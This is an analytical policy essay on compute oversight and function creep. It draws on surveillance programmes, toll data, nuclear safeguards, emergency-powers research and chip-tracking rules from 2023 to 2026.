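The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk since 2001 on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 the government persuaded the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve this under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. It argued that all the records were relevant because analysts could not know in advance which ones they would need. The court met in secret and heard only from the government. Its orders covered the numbers, times and lengths of nearly all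 calls handled by certain companies, but not what people said. The government did not need a new statute, and most Americans had no way to know that the court had reinterpreted the existing one.

The court did impose limits. The NSA could keep records for five years and start a search only from a number that it reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. It could then follow calls up to three steps from that number. If every number had 75 contacts that no other number shared, a search from one suspect would still reach more than 420,000 numbers. The agency also broke the rules for more than two years. In early 2009 it told the court that it had been comparing new records every day with a list of about 17,800 numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 had met the required standard.

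The programme became public in June 2013, when *The Guardian* published a court order leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent government agency, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The board found that in seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Three of the five members concluded that the programme had no adequate legal basis and recommended ending it.

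Rachel Brand, one of the two who disagreed, argued against judging a preventive programme only by the attacks it has already stopped. John Inglis, then the NSA's deputy director, called the programme an insurance policy. This is also the argument for standby compute oversight, and it has some force, because a safeguard can be worth having even if nobody has used it yet. But terrorist plots did occur during those seven years, and investigators solved them by other means, which is stronger evidence against the programme's value as insurance than seven years without plots would have been.

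Congress ended bulk collection with the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015, effective that November. The phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to request those within two steps of a particular suspect. In 2018 the agency announced that it was deleting all the records it had received since 2015, because companies had sent some that it had no right to hold. It closed this narrower system early in 2019, and the legal authority expired in March 2020. The board found that the system had cost about $100 million and had twice produced information that the FBI did not already have.

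For compute oversight, the main danger in this case is a vague word in a law that a closed court interprets. The court read "relevant" broadly enough to cover almost everyone's calls. A rule that let an agency request any compute records "relevant to national security" could expand in the same way while the system officially remained at level 3. Publishing the court's opinions would not prevent an agency from asking for too much, but it would let legislators see how the court had interpreted the law.

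### German lorry tolls

Germany has charged heavy lorries to use its motorways since January 2005. Most lorries carry a unit that works out their route by satellite, and cameras on bridges check that drivers have paid. The system therefore records where many vehicles have been. Police were interested in these records before the toll began, and in August 2003 a local court in Gummersbach ordered the toll company to provide data for a criminal case.

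The German parliament responded in 2004 with an unusually explicit rule that allows the authorities to use the data only for the purposes of the toll law and bars anyone from passing it on, using it or seizing it under any other legislation. This closes the gap that surprised Singapore's minister. In 2006, a regional court in Magdeburg refused prosecutors' request for toll data because of the ban.

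The ban has outlasted three attempts to change the law. In late 2005, Interior Minister Wolfgang Schäuble wanted to allow the use of toll data in investigating serious crimes. In 2013, police arrested a lorry driver who had fired at other vehicles on the motorways for years, and the head of the federal criminal police argued that toll data would have helped to catch him. Later that year, another interior minister, Hans-Peter Friedrich, raised the idea during coalition negotiations, but the negotiators dropped it. A later government could still repeal the ban, but only in public and with a vote in parliament.

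The ban has made some criminal investigations harder. To find the gunman, police had to set up their own number-plate readers on motorways, which recorded many drivers who had nothing to do with the case. In 2017 detectives in Freiburg identified a lorry driver as the murderer of a young woman with the help of toll data from Austria, where the law allowed police to use it. Germany gave up evidence of this kind to keep the toll system to its purpose. One can reasonably think it gave up too much, but the ban stayed in place even after the kind of crime that usually leads parliaments to make exceptions.

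Publishing anonymous totals was less controversial. Since 2018 Germany's statistical office has used toll data to publish an index of lorry traffic as an early sign of how the economy is doing. A ban on secondary uses of compute records could similarly allow published totals.

### Nuclear safeguards after Iraq

Supporters of compute oversight can point to nuclear inspections as a case where tightening was justified. States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the standard agreement from the early 1970s, the agency's inspectors mostly checked that declared material was still where it should be. They had the right to request special inspections elsewhere but hardly ever used it.

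Iraq exploited the fact that IAEA inspectors checked only what it had declared. They regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, while Iraqi scientists secretly worked on a method of enriching uranium in other buildings on the same site. The IAEA discovered the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council ordered it to let inspectors go anywhere. Until then, the inspections had given other countries more reassurance than the facts justified, and a compute register that covered only declared chips could do the same.

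The agency began to use more of its existing powers, and in May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which gave it new ones. States that accept the protocol must report on much more of their nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for another inspection. They can also swab surfaces to check for traces of undeclared material.

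In the terms used for compute oversight, inspectors gained more data, wider coverage and stronger powers. But the purpose stayed the same, so the change does not fit Koops's definition of function creep. Governments negotiated it openly in response to an obvious failure. The protocol lets states protect commercial secrets during a visit, and the agency can cut back some routine inspections where it has found no sign of undeclared activity.

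The new powers were also slow to arrive and depended on consent. Six years passed between the discovery and the model protocol, and each state then had to accept it separately. More than 140 have brought it into force, but Brazil and Argentina have not. Iran applied it for two periods and stopped both times. When the IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea in 1993, the country refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. An overseer of AI chips could face similar delays if it had to negotiate new powers after an alarm, which is a reason to agree on the emergency terms beforehand.

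Critics can also point to Iraq, where a separate UN commission searched for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. *The Washington Post* reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used the commission's equipment to listen to Iraqi military communications. This was function creep in an inspection system with a strong justification, and it gave other governments a reason to be wary of letting inspectors in.

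### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a chip, designed by the NSA, that would encrypt phone calls while still letting the police decrypt them. Each chip had its own key, which the government would split in half, giving each half to a different agency. With legal authorisation, the police could obtain both halves and decrypt a suspect's calls.

Both key-holders belonged to the executive branch, so they were a weaker check than a quorum of independent parties. Civil-liberties groups objected to the access itself, and technology companies expected foreign customers to avoid American products that contained it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the mechanism. Each call carried a field that let the police find the right key, and the chip detected forged fields with a checksum of only 16 bits. A user could try random fields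 until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts, and then make encrypted calls that the police could not read.

Use of the chip was voluntary, so buyers could decline it, and the government had abandoned the project by 1996. Buyers of AI chips would have less choice if the few companies that design those chips all added the same control. Blaze's result is more directly relevant because he found a serious flaw in a design by one of the world's most experienced cryptographic agencies. If the chip had been in millions of phones by then, correcting the flaw would have required replacing the chips.

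### Why famous cases mislead

The six cases here are all well known, so the share of them that expanded is not a useful guide to how often compute oversight would expand. Systems that expand cause scandals that people remember, while a register that does the same job for forty years gets no headlines. If 20 out of 100 monitoring systems expanded, and people heard about 16 of those but only eight of the 80 that stayed within their limits, two-thirds of the systems people knew about would have expanded, although the true share would be one in five.

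The bias can also work the other way. In 2012 almost anybody listing American surveillance systems would have put Section 215 among those that had stayed within their original purpose, because its expansion was still secret. Some systems that appear contained today may also have expanded in secret, and others are too new to show whether they will expand. The cases are therefore better evidence about what makes a limit hold than about how often limits fail. For example, they show that a limit set out explicitly in statute can hold under pressure for years, and that a minister's promise can be false from the start.

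A phone travels with one person and can reveal whom they meet, whereas AI chips sit in data centres whose locations are often already public. The privacy harms in these cases are therefore a poor guide to levels 1 and 2. They become more relevant at level 4 and above, where an overseer might see logs that name users.

Chip owners are also few and rich. A company that thinks an overseer has broken the law can hire lawyers and complain to legislators, which most of TraceTogether's users could not easily do. But those users noticed when their government broke its promise, and their anger led to a new law within a month. If an overseer and a handful of cloud companies quietly agreed to share more data, the companies' customers might never find out.

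None of the six systems was tested by the kind of emergency people fear from AI. The pandemic apps were built after the danger was obvious, and Singapore's standby system closed without being needed. The phone-records programme comes closest to a system kept for rare disasters, but terrorism does not usually threaten a whole civilisation.

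## Cross-country data on emergency powers

Researchers can study how often governments misuse standby powers by counting every state of emergency, a formal declaration that gives a government extra powers for a time. Such a count includes the many emergencies that few people abroad heard of, as well as the famous ones. Nobody has made a similar count of monitoring systems, so the figures below describe legal powers. Some of them are much more relevant to chip oversight than others.

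### Does easier access lead to more emergencies?

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have done much of the cross-country research on emergency powers. In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2018) they built an index from six features of a constitution's emergency rules. *Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (2018) uses such rules to explain which countries declared emergencies between 1985 and 2014, when at least 137 did so at least once. It distinguishes the obstacles to declaring an emergency, such as needing someone's approval, from the extra power a government gains by declaring one.

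Where constitutions made it easy to declare an emergency, governments declared more emergencies over natural disasters, but not more over political turmoil. Emergencies over turmoil were more likely during an economic crisis. Constitutions are usually older than the emergencies declared under them, so those emergencies can't have produced the rules. But a country may choose easy rules because it floods often, and then the floods would explain part of the difference in how many disaster emergencies governments declare.

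If the same pattern holds for compute, a low threshold for tightening oversight would mostly lead to more tightening after real but modest incidents, such as a break-in by AI agents that the company has already stopped. Requiring more signatures should make such responses less common, but it might do much less to restrain a government that feels politically threatened.

Bjørnskov and Voigt also found that countries with no emergency rules in their constitutions declared emergencies more often than countries with them. Supporters of early preparation could cite this as evidence that leaving a power unwritten doesn't stop governments from using it. However, it supports only the legal half of their case, because a president can improvise a declaration in an afternoon but can't build a way to shut down compute that quickly.

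### What governments do with the extra powers

*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) provides the most direct evidence of misuse. It identifies 115 of 853 declarations, or about 13%, as unlawful. This probably underestimates misuse, because a government can follow the constitution and still declare an emergency it doesn't need. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies.

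Emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the declaration, which seems to count against adding more checks. A stricter rule may give governments more requirements to break, or governments that expect to lose the vote may not hold it. Both explanations depend on ministers being able to ignore the constitution, so neither applies to a quorum built into chips. A chip that works as designed won't install an update with a missing signature.

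In *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (2020), Bjørnskov and Voigt studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. Governments were more likely to declare an emergency when there were more terrorist incidents and less likely to do so in election years, presumably because they think emergencies are unpopular. Repression rose substantially once an emergency was in force. Countries under an emergency were also more likely to suffer further attacks, which could mean that emergencies don't prevent attacks, or that governments declare them where they correctly expect more violence.

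*Emergencies* (2022), by Bjørnskov and Voigt, examines whether constitutional emergency powers help governments cope with natural disasters. Disasters of a given severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency power. Basic human rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. Bjørnskov and Voigt did not expect the result on deaths, and think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and the study did not test it. Countries that grant their leaders sweeping powers may also have worse hospitals or building standards, which would raise the death toll with or without an emergency law.

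The result on deaths is weak evidence about remote disabling, because stopping a chip ends whatever it was computing, whereas ruling by decree does not stop a flood. So although more power apparently doesn't avert more harm in this large dataset, that does little to undermine the opposite assumption in the worked example of a standing system. The finding on human rights is more relevant, because it concerns how easily a government can start using its powers, which the designer of a compute system also has to decide.

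### States of emergency and democratic decline

Critics are most likely to quote the finding in *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The paper examined 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. It came from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which measures democracy using the judgements of about 3,000 country experts.

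The estimate isn't very stable. The first edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59%, also for 60 democracies over the same years. It compared emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of a disease and can also make the patient worse.

An example with invented numbers shows how strongly emergencies could be correlated with democratic decline even if they were only a symptom of having a leader inclined to abuse power. Suppose such leaders govern for 200 out of 1,000 years. Democratic decline begins in 10% of the years under them and 2% of the other years, and emergencies have no effect on it. The only other difference is that leaders inclined to abuse power declare emergencies more often.

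| | Years under an emergency | Declines that begin in them | Years without one | Declines that begin in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders inclined to abuse power | 90 | 9.0 | 110 | 11.0 |
| Other leaders | 120 | 2.4 | 680 | 13.6 |
| Total | 210 | 11.4 (5.4%) | 790 | 24.6 (3.1%) |

Democratic decline is 74% more likely under a state of emergency, although no emergency caused any of the decline. Statistical controls can correct for the kind of leader each country had only as far as someone has measured it. An economic crisis could also produce a false link, because it makes governments more likely to declare emergencies over turmoil and may damage democracy by itself.

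This weakens the figure as evidence that emergency powers corrupt the governments that use them. It doesn't help supporters of standby oversight much, though, because the correlation alone is enough to indicate who would hold the power. In the example, abusive leaders account for 20% of all years but 43% of the years under an emergency. A law that allowed tightening only during a declared emergency would therefore give the power disproportionately to abusive leaders.

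Data on official declarations also miss some of the problem. The Israel Democracy Institute compared five formerly stable democracies that had become markedly more autocratic. Besides formal emergency powers, their governments relied on other laws that worked in much the same way, and on the language of emergency to make ordinary measures seem urgent. Neither would appear in a dataset of declarations, nor would compute oversight that an agency tightened through ordinary regulation.

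### Did the pandemic measures recede?

COVID-19 let researchers observe nearly every government taking emergency powers at once. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* reports V-Dem's data on violations of democratic standards in each country's response, such as emergency measures without a time limit, abusive enforcement and restrictions on the legislature. The number of states with no violations or only minor ones rose from 48 in the second quarter of 2020 to 83 a year later. Of the 44 states with major violations, 30 were autocracies.

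Election postponements followed a similar course. According to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*, authorities postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 and held about twice as many on schedule. Postponement was normal in April 2020 and then became much rarer. Every democracy that postponed a vote in the first eight months of 2020 also agreed on a new date.

Most of these powers did recede, and much faster than Higgs's ratchet would suggest, partly because courts and parliaments in many democracies pushed back. They sometimes went too far, and *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* mentions courts that forced governments to drop useful quarantine and testing rules. Researchers who compared V-Dem's data with death rates early in the pandemic found no relationship between violations of democratic standards and reported mortality. The governments that committed violations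 therefore did not obviously save more lives, although reported deaths are a poor measure in countries that hide them.

The state of a country's democracy before the pandemic seems to have mattered a great deal. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of the research, cites a study by Lewkowicz and colleagues in which countries with a stronger rule of law and more democratic elections had a lower risk of backsliding. This is again a correlation, but it is hard to see how the pandemic could have caused differences in the rule of law that existed before it. Other researchers say the pandemic sped up a decline that had already begun in El Salvador, India and Indonesia.

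Compute oversight might recede more slowly than lockdowns did, because few people outside the industry would notice it.

### The American record of renewals

The United States has the best-documented expiry clause. As The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains, the National Emergencies Act of 1976 ends an emergency after a year by default and lets Congress end one by passing a resolution. The president can prevent the expiry by publishing a renewal notice, and since 1985 has also been able to veto the resolution.

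The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list dated 24 June 2026 from a legal research institute in New York, records 91 declarations. Its status notes give this count:

| Outcome | Declarations |
|---|---|
| Still in force | 51 |
| Unclear, because the order may only have extended an older emergency | 2 |
| Ended by a president | 32 |
| Lapsed without renewal | 5 |
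| Ended by Congress | 1 |

Three of the 51 emergencies have no renewal notice on the list, although the president amended them after their first anniversary. On 26 August 2026 Donald Trump declared another emergency, over the security of the electricity grid, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency* (2026). That brings the total to 52 if none of the others has ended since June.

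Of the 51 emergencies, 24 are more than ten years old, and the oldest dates from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979. If each anniversary that an emergency survived counts as a renewal, presidents have renewed the emergencies on the list roughly 800 times and let five lapse, which is fewer than 1% of the deadlines.

Of the five emergencies that lapsed, only the swine flu emergency of 2009 left nothing similar behind. One of the others concerned Iran, which was already the subject of another emergency. A new declaration replaced the one on Russian uranium before it ran out. The 2020 emergency over the electricity grid returned in August 2026, and the subject of the critical minerals emergency came back in 2025 as an extension of the energy emergency.

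The 32 emergencies that presidents ended are better evidence that powers can recede. Sanctions on South Africa ended in 1991 as apartheid was collapsing, and those on Liberia ended in 2015. But some of the 32 ended only because a newer, broader emergency absorbed them.

A high renewal rate can reflect lasting threats rather than officials clinging to power. Most of these emergencies impose sanctions on foreigners, and some of the threats behind them, such as North Korea's weapons, remain. Inertia plays a part too. In 2014 Barack Obama ended the substantive provisions of a 2003 emergency over Iraq but left the emergency in place, and presidents have renewed it every year since. Trump's 2026 renewal of the emergency declared after the September 2001 attacks was its 25th. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* quotes Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury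 official, on the sanctions framework dating from September 2001: "No one decided the framework should be permanent and designed it accordingly." She added that presidents had since used it against Venezuela and fentanyl, targets its drafters never had in mind.

Two examples on the list are close to compute oversight. Presidents have declared six emergencies just to keep export controls in effect when the law authorizing them expired, and the one from 2001 is still in force. The October 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report very large training runs, appears on the list as an amendment to a 2015 emergency over cyberattacks.

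How often presidents use the Act depends heavily on who is president. beSpacific's *How Trump Used 10 Emergency Declarations to Justify Hundreds of Actions* cites a New York Times analysis that found an average of about seven declarations per four-year term between 1981 and early 2025. Trump made 12 in the first 19 months of his second term. The Act hardly changed in that time, so easier access to its powers can't explain the rise. A compute oversight system could likewise stay within its limits under several governments and then expand under the next without a change to its rules.

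### When a limit holds but the policy continues

Trump's tariffs show that an emergency can continue even when a limit on emergency powers works. In 2025 he declared an emergency over trade and used it to impose tariffs on most of the world. Fair Observer's *US Supreme Court Curtails Presidential Emergency Powers* reports that the Court ruled 6–3 that the emergency law did not allow this. He renewed the trade emergency in March 2026, after the ruling.

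He also moved the tariffs to a different law, which limited them to 150 days. The historian Heather Cox Richardson writes in *July 26, 2026* that when the 150 days ran out, he imposed new tariffs under a third law, which one law professor says allows them to be permanent. Importers still paid tariffs even though the court's ruling and the time limit were both upheld.

The government would find it harder to get around an expiry built into chips by switching to another statute, because the switch would not change what a chip reports. But the government could still use the other statute to order the chip's owner to hand over the same data.

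### Surveillance laws after 2001

In most national emergencies, the president decides whether his own powers continue. Congress kept that decision for itself in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 by setting 16 of the Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It extended the other two, including Section 215, nine times, some for only weeks, before letting them lapse for new investigations in March 2020.

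Section 702, a 2008 US law, lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. Congress renewed it at each of its first three main deadlines, in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

A vote in the legislature ended two powers out of 17, after more than 18 years. The sample is tiny, and legislators may have renewed the rest because they were useful. But the count understates the effect of expiry dates, which gave Congress repeated occasions to change the terms. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, when Section 215 was about to expire and the program's supporters needed Congress to act to keep it.

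For compute oversight, who must renew a power therefore looks at least as important as the length of its term. An annual deadline would probably add little protection if the oversight agency could extend it alone. Requiring a vote from people outside the agency gives them a chance to bargain, even if they nearly always vote yes.

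## Compute oversight in practice, 2023 to 2026

Rules written for AI compute are only a few years old. Their record is too short to estimate a rate of expansion, but it is the only evidence about chips themselves. It includes a reporting duty that one president created and the next abolished, a European law that tightened on a schedule, and American measures against chip smuggling that became much stricter in November 2026.

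### Reporting thresholds in the United States and Europe

Joe Biden signed the American executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Its reporting requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department when they planned or began a training run of more than 10^26 operations, how they protected the model from theft, and what their safety tests found. The threshold was lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but AlphaFold 2 would still have fallen below it.

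The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls, proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalized the rule. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. American oversight had gone from nothing to reported use (level 3) and back to nothing in less than fifteen months.

Under Higgs's ratchet, much of the duty should have survived, but very little did. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same figure of 10^26, but only to help decide which developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The federal duty was probably easy to abolish because Biden had created it on his own and no agency had yet organised its work around it. The episode is good evidence that a government can reverse light oversight. But a system that disappears when the presidency changes hands may be gone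 before an emergency comes, which makes it less reliable as insurance.

The European Union put its threshold in a statute, the AI Act of 2024. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, poses a "systemic risk". Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. They must also test the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

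On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, examine a model directly, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also tell a developer to restrict a model or take it off the European market.

The reporting duty brought Europe to level 3, and the enforcement powers brought it to level 4, because the Commission can now check what developers report. The power over sales resembles level 5, but it applies to models rather than chips, and a developer could keep training a model it had withdrawn. Both steps count as expansions, but neither was a slide, because legislators wrote both into the same law and set a date for the second, so anyone who accepted the reporting duty in 2024 could see that the enforcement powers would follow.

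The number of models the law covers is less settled. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a decision that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. It could raise the threshold as compute becomes cheaper, or lower it if better methods make smaller models dangerous. If it leaves the threshold unchanged, the law will cover more models every year.

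### Montana's right to compute

Montana has tried to limit compute rules in advance through its Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025. The act lets state and local authorities restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. American courts apply a similar test to many limits on free speech.

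The Act mainly caps levels 5 and 6. A licence or an off-switch clearly restricts use, but an ownership register does not obviously restrict anything, so the state could probably still create one. The Act also allows emergency restrictions, since preventing an AI disaster would surely count as a compelling interest, but a court would judge whether the need was real.

The Act doesn't bind the federal government, which sets export controls and would probably run any national system of chip oversight. A later Montana legislature could repeal it. The narrow tailoring requirement may also favour stopping one company's chips over stopping every large cluster, which would be the wrong preference if Buterin is right about persecution.

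### The Chip Security Act

Smuggling led the US Congress to take up chip oversight. A *Financial Times* investigation cited by Transformer found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. The researcher Erich Grunewald told Transformer that a shell company typically imports the chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments can range from a handful of chips to 10,000. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable.

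Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025 (US Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025)). Bill Huizenga, its sponsor in the House of Representatives, offered a much-revised text in June 2026, apparently for the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026)). The table compares the two versions.

| Provision | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on exported chips | Location verification within 180 days | Some means of detecting diversion within a year |
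| Reports of diversion or tampering | Required from licence holders | Commerce may require them |
| Study of further safeguards | Within one year, then yearly reviews from the second year | Within two years, then yearly for three more |
| What the study must examine | Resistance to tampering; verifying workloads; altering chips that someone acquired illegally; any other suitable method | Resistance to tampering; any other suitable method |
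| If Commerce approves a safeguard | It must require it | It may require it |
| Off-switches | No mention | The Act does not order them |
| Who must supply data for a chip register | Licence holders | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or exporting the chips |

The June text gave exporters several ways to satisfy the location requirement. An inspector could visit periodically, or an American company that keeps control of the chips could certify that it still has them all. An exporter might therefore comply without any chip sending a signal. A chip could also show its rough location by responding to a trusted server, or the Commerce Secretary could accept some other convincing method. The Secretary could ask for different methods from different regions and companies. Inspections and certificates first appeared in the drafts in July 2025 (House Rules Committee), and by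 August the deadline had been extended to a year (House Rules Committee, 2025).

The duty to report diversion also became weaker. In the original bill, a licence holder had to tell the government promptly about credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been the target of tampering. The version a House committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, still required reports when a check failed. The June text makes those reports optional.

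The study of further safeguards provides a built-in way to tighten oversight. The May 2025 text required the study to cover ways to verify workloads (level 4) and ways to alter what an illegally acquired chip can do, which could include disabling it remotely (level 6). The June text drops both requirements. But Commerce would still have to study any other method it considered appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation", so either idea could return to the study.

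Commerce could then impose a new safeguard without another vote in Congress. The studies would be due two, three, four and five years after enactment, and Commerce would have two years after each to act. If the bill became law in December 2026, Commerce could have until December 2033 to use this power. That is a long delay for supporters who fear an emergency soon, and for critics it means that an administration not yet elected may use the power.

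The clause on off-switches is a weaker cap than it first appears. It bars anyone from reading the June text as *directing* the Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, but it does not forbid the Secretary to require either. Another clause preserves all the Secretary's other powers under export-control law. A lawyer could argue that the study provision was never meant to authorise an off-switch, but a legislature that wanted a firm cap would have written "may not require".

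The same clauses exclude chips in the United States and chips not made for data centres, so the Act would not cover Americans' home computers. Coverage abroad is more flexible because the Secretary could add any country to the list of forbidden destinations.

Commerce could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, which would combine levels 1 and 2. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it could later help verify an AI treaty. The June text contains no list of permitted purposes like the one in the German toll law. It exempts decisions under the new rules from most court review by extending a section of the 2018 export-control law to them, but it does require public consultation.

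Money would be little obstacle. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would cost the government about $12 million from 2026 to 2031, excluding what chipmakers and their customers would have to pay.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to none, according to Bill Huizenga's office. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said the bill was meant to keep advanced chips away from the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support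 for a group of chip bills that members of his committee want in the final defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The Chip Security Act was one of the chip bills being considered for the defence bill, but it was not yet law.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review that next year he will propose a successor requiring licences to operate advanced chips. Each chip would have to verify its licence before it connected. The present Act would only let the government find diverted chips, not disable them, according to Infobae's summary of the interview. Foster's plan would go directly to level 5, and would also amount to level 6 if chips could not work without a valid licence.

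### Nvidia's change of position

In August 2025 Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argued against any built-in means of disabling its chips remotely. If a single control works on every chip, an attacker who learns how to use it can stop them all. Nvidia listed machines that rely on its processors, including MRI scanners and air-traffic radar systems. It also cited the Clipper chip and pointed out that a permanent flaw in hardware would be beyond the user's control.

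This is a strong argument against level 6, and Blaze's discovery supports it. It is much weaker against location checks, which don't require the ability to stop anything. The Chip Security Act would also cover only chips for data centres, which leaves out many of the machines on Nvidia's list. Nvidia made a similar distinction when it accepted optional software that monitors chips with the user's knowledge and consent, but objected to controls that the user can't refuse.

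The post was partly a reply to Chinese authorities, who had questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. Transformer linked their concern to the American proposals for tracking. According to TRT World, by December 2025 China's main cybersecurity regulator had asked Nvidia whether location features could serve as backdoors for the United States, and Nvidia denied that they could. China's reaction shows that even level 2 can make a chipmaker less trusted abroad. Vipra predicted that controls in chips would push other countries to develop their own. China was already trying to do that, so its reaction doesn't show how much difference the tracking proposals made.

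The software Nvidia was preparing that December was consistent with the distinction it had drawn. Customers could choose to install it to monitor their chips, and it estimated each chip's location from signal delays to Nvidia's servers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool, called Fleet Intelligence, could identify the country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

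Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that an open-source program on each server collects data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program can read the data but not change anything. On the two newest generations of chips, it can also use attestation to confirm that the parts are genuine.

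Nvidia later moved to make the software mandatory for some companies. In early November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to show government auditors which chips they have and where (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). Nvidia would also visit customers after delivery. The company gave no start date and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, disclosed no penalties.

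The tool covered more than 100,000 chips by then. If each counted as one H100, that would be only about 0.5% of the world's stock in May 2026. But a chipmaker with more than 60% of the market could use such a tool to bring most of the world's AI chips to level 2 without any legislature voting on it. No statute limits what Nvidia's program may collect, and the company can change the program with an update. Nvidia also holds the data, and because it is an American company, American authorities can order it to hand over records.

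Nvidia no longer holds that location software should be the customer's choice, though it has not reversed its position on off-switches. The company said it wanted to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It also had a more immediate reason, since its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to face three congressional committees.

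### The remote-access rule

An overseer can know where a chip is without knowing who uses it. Chinese companies that couldn't buy Nvidia's newest chips were renting time on them in Southeast Asian data centres. On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule against this, effective three days later.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies that have their headquarters, or a parent's headquarters, in China or another place under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the threshold as a total performance score of 12 million, equal to about 750 H100s at full power. The threshold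 applies to one data centre or to several that work as a unit.

The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts to serve a restricted company above the threshold, its owner needs a licence (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain one. Exporters are expected to keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting conditions.

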